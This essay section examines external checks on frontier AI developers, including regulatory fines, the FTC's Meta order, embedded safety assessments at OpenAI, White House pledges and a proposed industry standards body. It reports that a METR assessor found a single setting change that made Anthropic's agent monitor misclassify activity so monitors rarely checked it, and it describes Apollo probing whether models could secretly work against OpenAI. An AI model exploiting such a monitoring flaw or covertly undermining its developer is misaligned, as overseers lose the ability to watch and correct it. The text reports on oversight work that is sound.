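The EU's penalties are much heavier than California's. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It doesn't appear to have publicly used either power on a frontier model yet, so it isn't clear how closely it will examine a developer's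 claim that a risk was acceptable.

### A regulator's order that imposes a review

A regulator can also require a single company to set up a review, usually after the company has broken the law. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook, now Meta, of violating a 2012 order about its users' privacy. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in 2020 and lasts for twenty years.

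Under the new order, Meta must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch, and document the review. The chief executive must certify compliance every quarter, and a false certification can lead to personal penalties. An FTC-approved outside assessor examines the privacy programme every two years.

The order meets several of the conditions for an enforceable rule, because it has a trigger, requires evidence and carries heavy penalties. But Meta's own staff do the reviews, and the order doesn't specify how much privacy risk should stop a product. In May 2025, press reports described a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk reviews, though Meta said people would still handle new and complicated issues. Automating routine cases may be reasonable, but the plan shows how much control a company keeps over a review that a regulator has imposed.

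The FTC proposed a stronger version in May 2023, when it alleged that Meta hadn't fully complied with its order. It wanted to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme met the order's requirements. Meta called the proposal a "political stunt" and fought it in court. The ban would let an outside assessor block launches, though the assessor would judge the whole programme and not each product.

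Regulators can sometimes delay a launch with much less effort, by pointing to a missing document instead of proving that the product is dangerous. In June 2023 Google postponed the release of its Bard chatbot in the EU after Ireland's data protection regulator said it hadn't received a privacy assessment. Google launched Bard there a month later, with more information and controls for users.

### Assessors inside the building

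Outside evaluators have tested frontier models before release for several years, usually by querying them remotely, but their independence has limits. For example, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

Evaluators also learn little from remote tests about how a developer uses a model internally. Charnock and colleagues argue for *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought an outsider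 without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot the flaw.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did a second assessment at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. It took six days instead of the planned two. The evaluators couldn't query the main model, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both cases suggest that access to a company's systems is valuable, but a short visit by a few people can't establish that the company is safe.

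Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would disclose whether any removal affected their conclusions. If the developer didn't deal with a serious concern, the evaluators would take it to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

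OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each assessment covers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares this role to contract work.

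Transluce published the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, along with records of earlier training runs and documents from safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment and controls its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

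These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

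OpenAI has let outsiders see material that most companies would never share, and no law required it to. But an assessor who can't read unplanned conversations is less likely to find a problem that nobody at OpenAI thought to mention. The limit on publishing also matters because internal models can cause harm before any public release, as happened in the breach of Hugging Face.

None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. The most powerful provision may be that Transluce gives its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. The committee can block a release but has only part-time members, so a detailed warning from independent experts could make its veto much more useful. But the warning has to arrive before the launch, and the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to wait for it.

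Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessors to inspectors in other industries. At least two government inspectors are based at every US nuclear power plant, and a US slaughterhouse can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. OpenAI, however, could keep training and releasing models without Transluce's staff present.

### Customers who demand evidence

Customers can enforce requirements on their own by refusing to buy a product that doesn't meet them. Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a vendor instead of building it. As a condition of the sale, the shop can require the test logs for the exact version it will use, 300 attacks by a tester it chooses, and notice before the vendor changes the underlying model. The shop can also write a penalty into the contract, such as requiring the vendor to repay any refund that the agent issues above the $100 limit.

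A small shop can't make such demands of a frontier developer, but a large bank or a federal agency might. Customers also mostly ask about harm to themselves. The shop cares more about wrongly paid refunds than about valid claims that the agent refuses, so it may never ask for evidence about wrongful refusals. Customer pressure is therefore a poor substitute for rules that protect people outside the contract.

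### Government testing without a legal veto

The US government has some influence over releases even where it has no published rule. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it first gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the government had asked for this limited start. The government therefore slowed a frontier release from outside the company, but only by request. The public can't tell which finding led to the request or what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

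CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but still hadn't published it in September. Keeping the framework secret may protect details that attackers could use, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats all developers alike or whether a model passed.

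The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the government's AI testing centre, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. That could help urgent findings reach people with the power to act. It could also let political staff influence test results, which would matter a great deal if those results ever decided whether a model could be released.

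In late September six companies signed a White House agreement that includes independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported the agreement's first deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

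The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December, release three models in the spring and receive the first report in the summer without missing a deadline.

### The proposed standards body

Some developers want a permanent organisation to set common rules. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration considered creating an independent regulator that would vet AI models with help from the industry. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea.

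OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies plan to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

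According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The founders hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models.

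Common standards would help, because an auditor can't say much about whether a company's safeguards are "appropriate". But the plan lacks FINRA's legal backing. Most American stockbroking firms that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency oversees its work. Nothing similar would prevent an AI developer from leaving SAFA after a failed test and releasing its model anyway.

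### Slowness, capture and weak expertise

Companies often argue that outside checks are too slow for AI, and the evidence partly supports them. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will take effect more than three years after the Act became law. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra. Even a quarterly report could describe a model the company has already replaced, and a yearly audit could miss several models.

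This is a good reason not to put detailed technical thresholds into a law that takes years to amend. It is a weaker argument against outside checks in general, because permanent assessors would already have access and contracts. The Bard case also shows that a regulator can act quickly when the question is simple.

Capture, in which checkers come to serve the interests of those they check, is harder to prevent. A standards body that three developers set up may write rules they already meet. Assessors who want to be invited back may soften a finding without admitting it to themselves. Government testers can come under political pressure too, so moving the work from companies to the state doesn't remove the problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, making them disclose conflicts of interest, and requiring a waiting period before they join a developer they have assessed. OpenAI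 chose its assessor in all four cases, and it would also help if developers couldn't do this.

The shortage of experts makes capture more likely. According to 李, the candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI nonprofit's board and advises the government's testing centre, though the organisers hadn't approached everyone on the list. The list shows how few people have the necessary knowledge and how easily one person could end up working for the developer, the tester and the standard-setter, though it doesn't suggest that either candidate would act improperly. Some members of SAFA's working group also doubted that the government's centre had enough resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

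Outsiders can still be useful without knowing more than the company about everything. METR's employee found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks, although Anthropic's engineers knew the system far better. Limited expertise is a bigger obstacle for an official deciding whether a model is safe enough than for an assessor trying to find a specific fault.

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology raises a more serious problem: outside testers can find flaws but can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to fix what they find. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators compulsory. That would guarantee scrutiny, but evaluators would also need a way to delay a release.

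A law could provide outside enforcement without asking officials to judge each model. It could forbid the release of a frontier model until an assessor from outside the company has published a report, confirmed that the company gave them the access they needed, and received a written answer to every serious finding. A regulator can check all three quickly. The assessor would need a deadline, perhaps thirty days, so that they couldn't block a model by making endless requests. A company could still give a poor answer and release the model, but the finding and the answer would be public before any customer used it.
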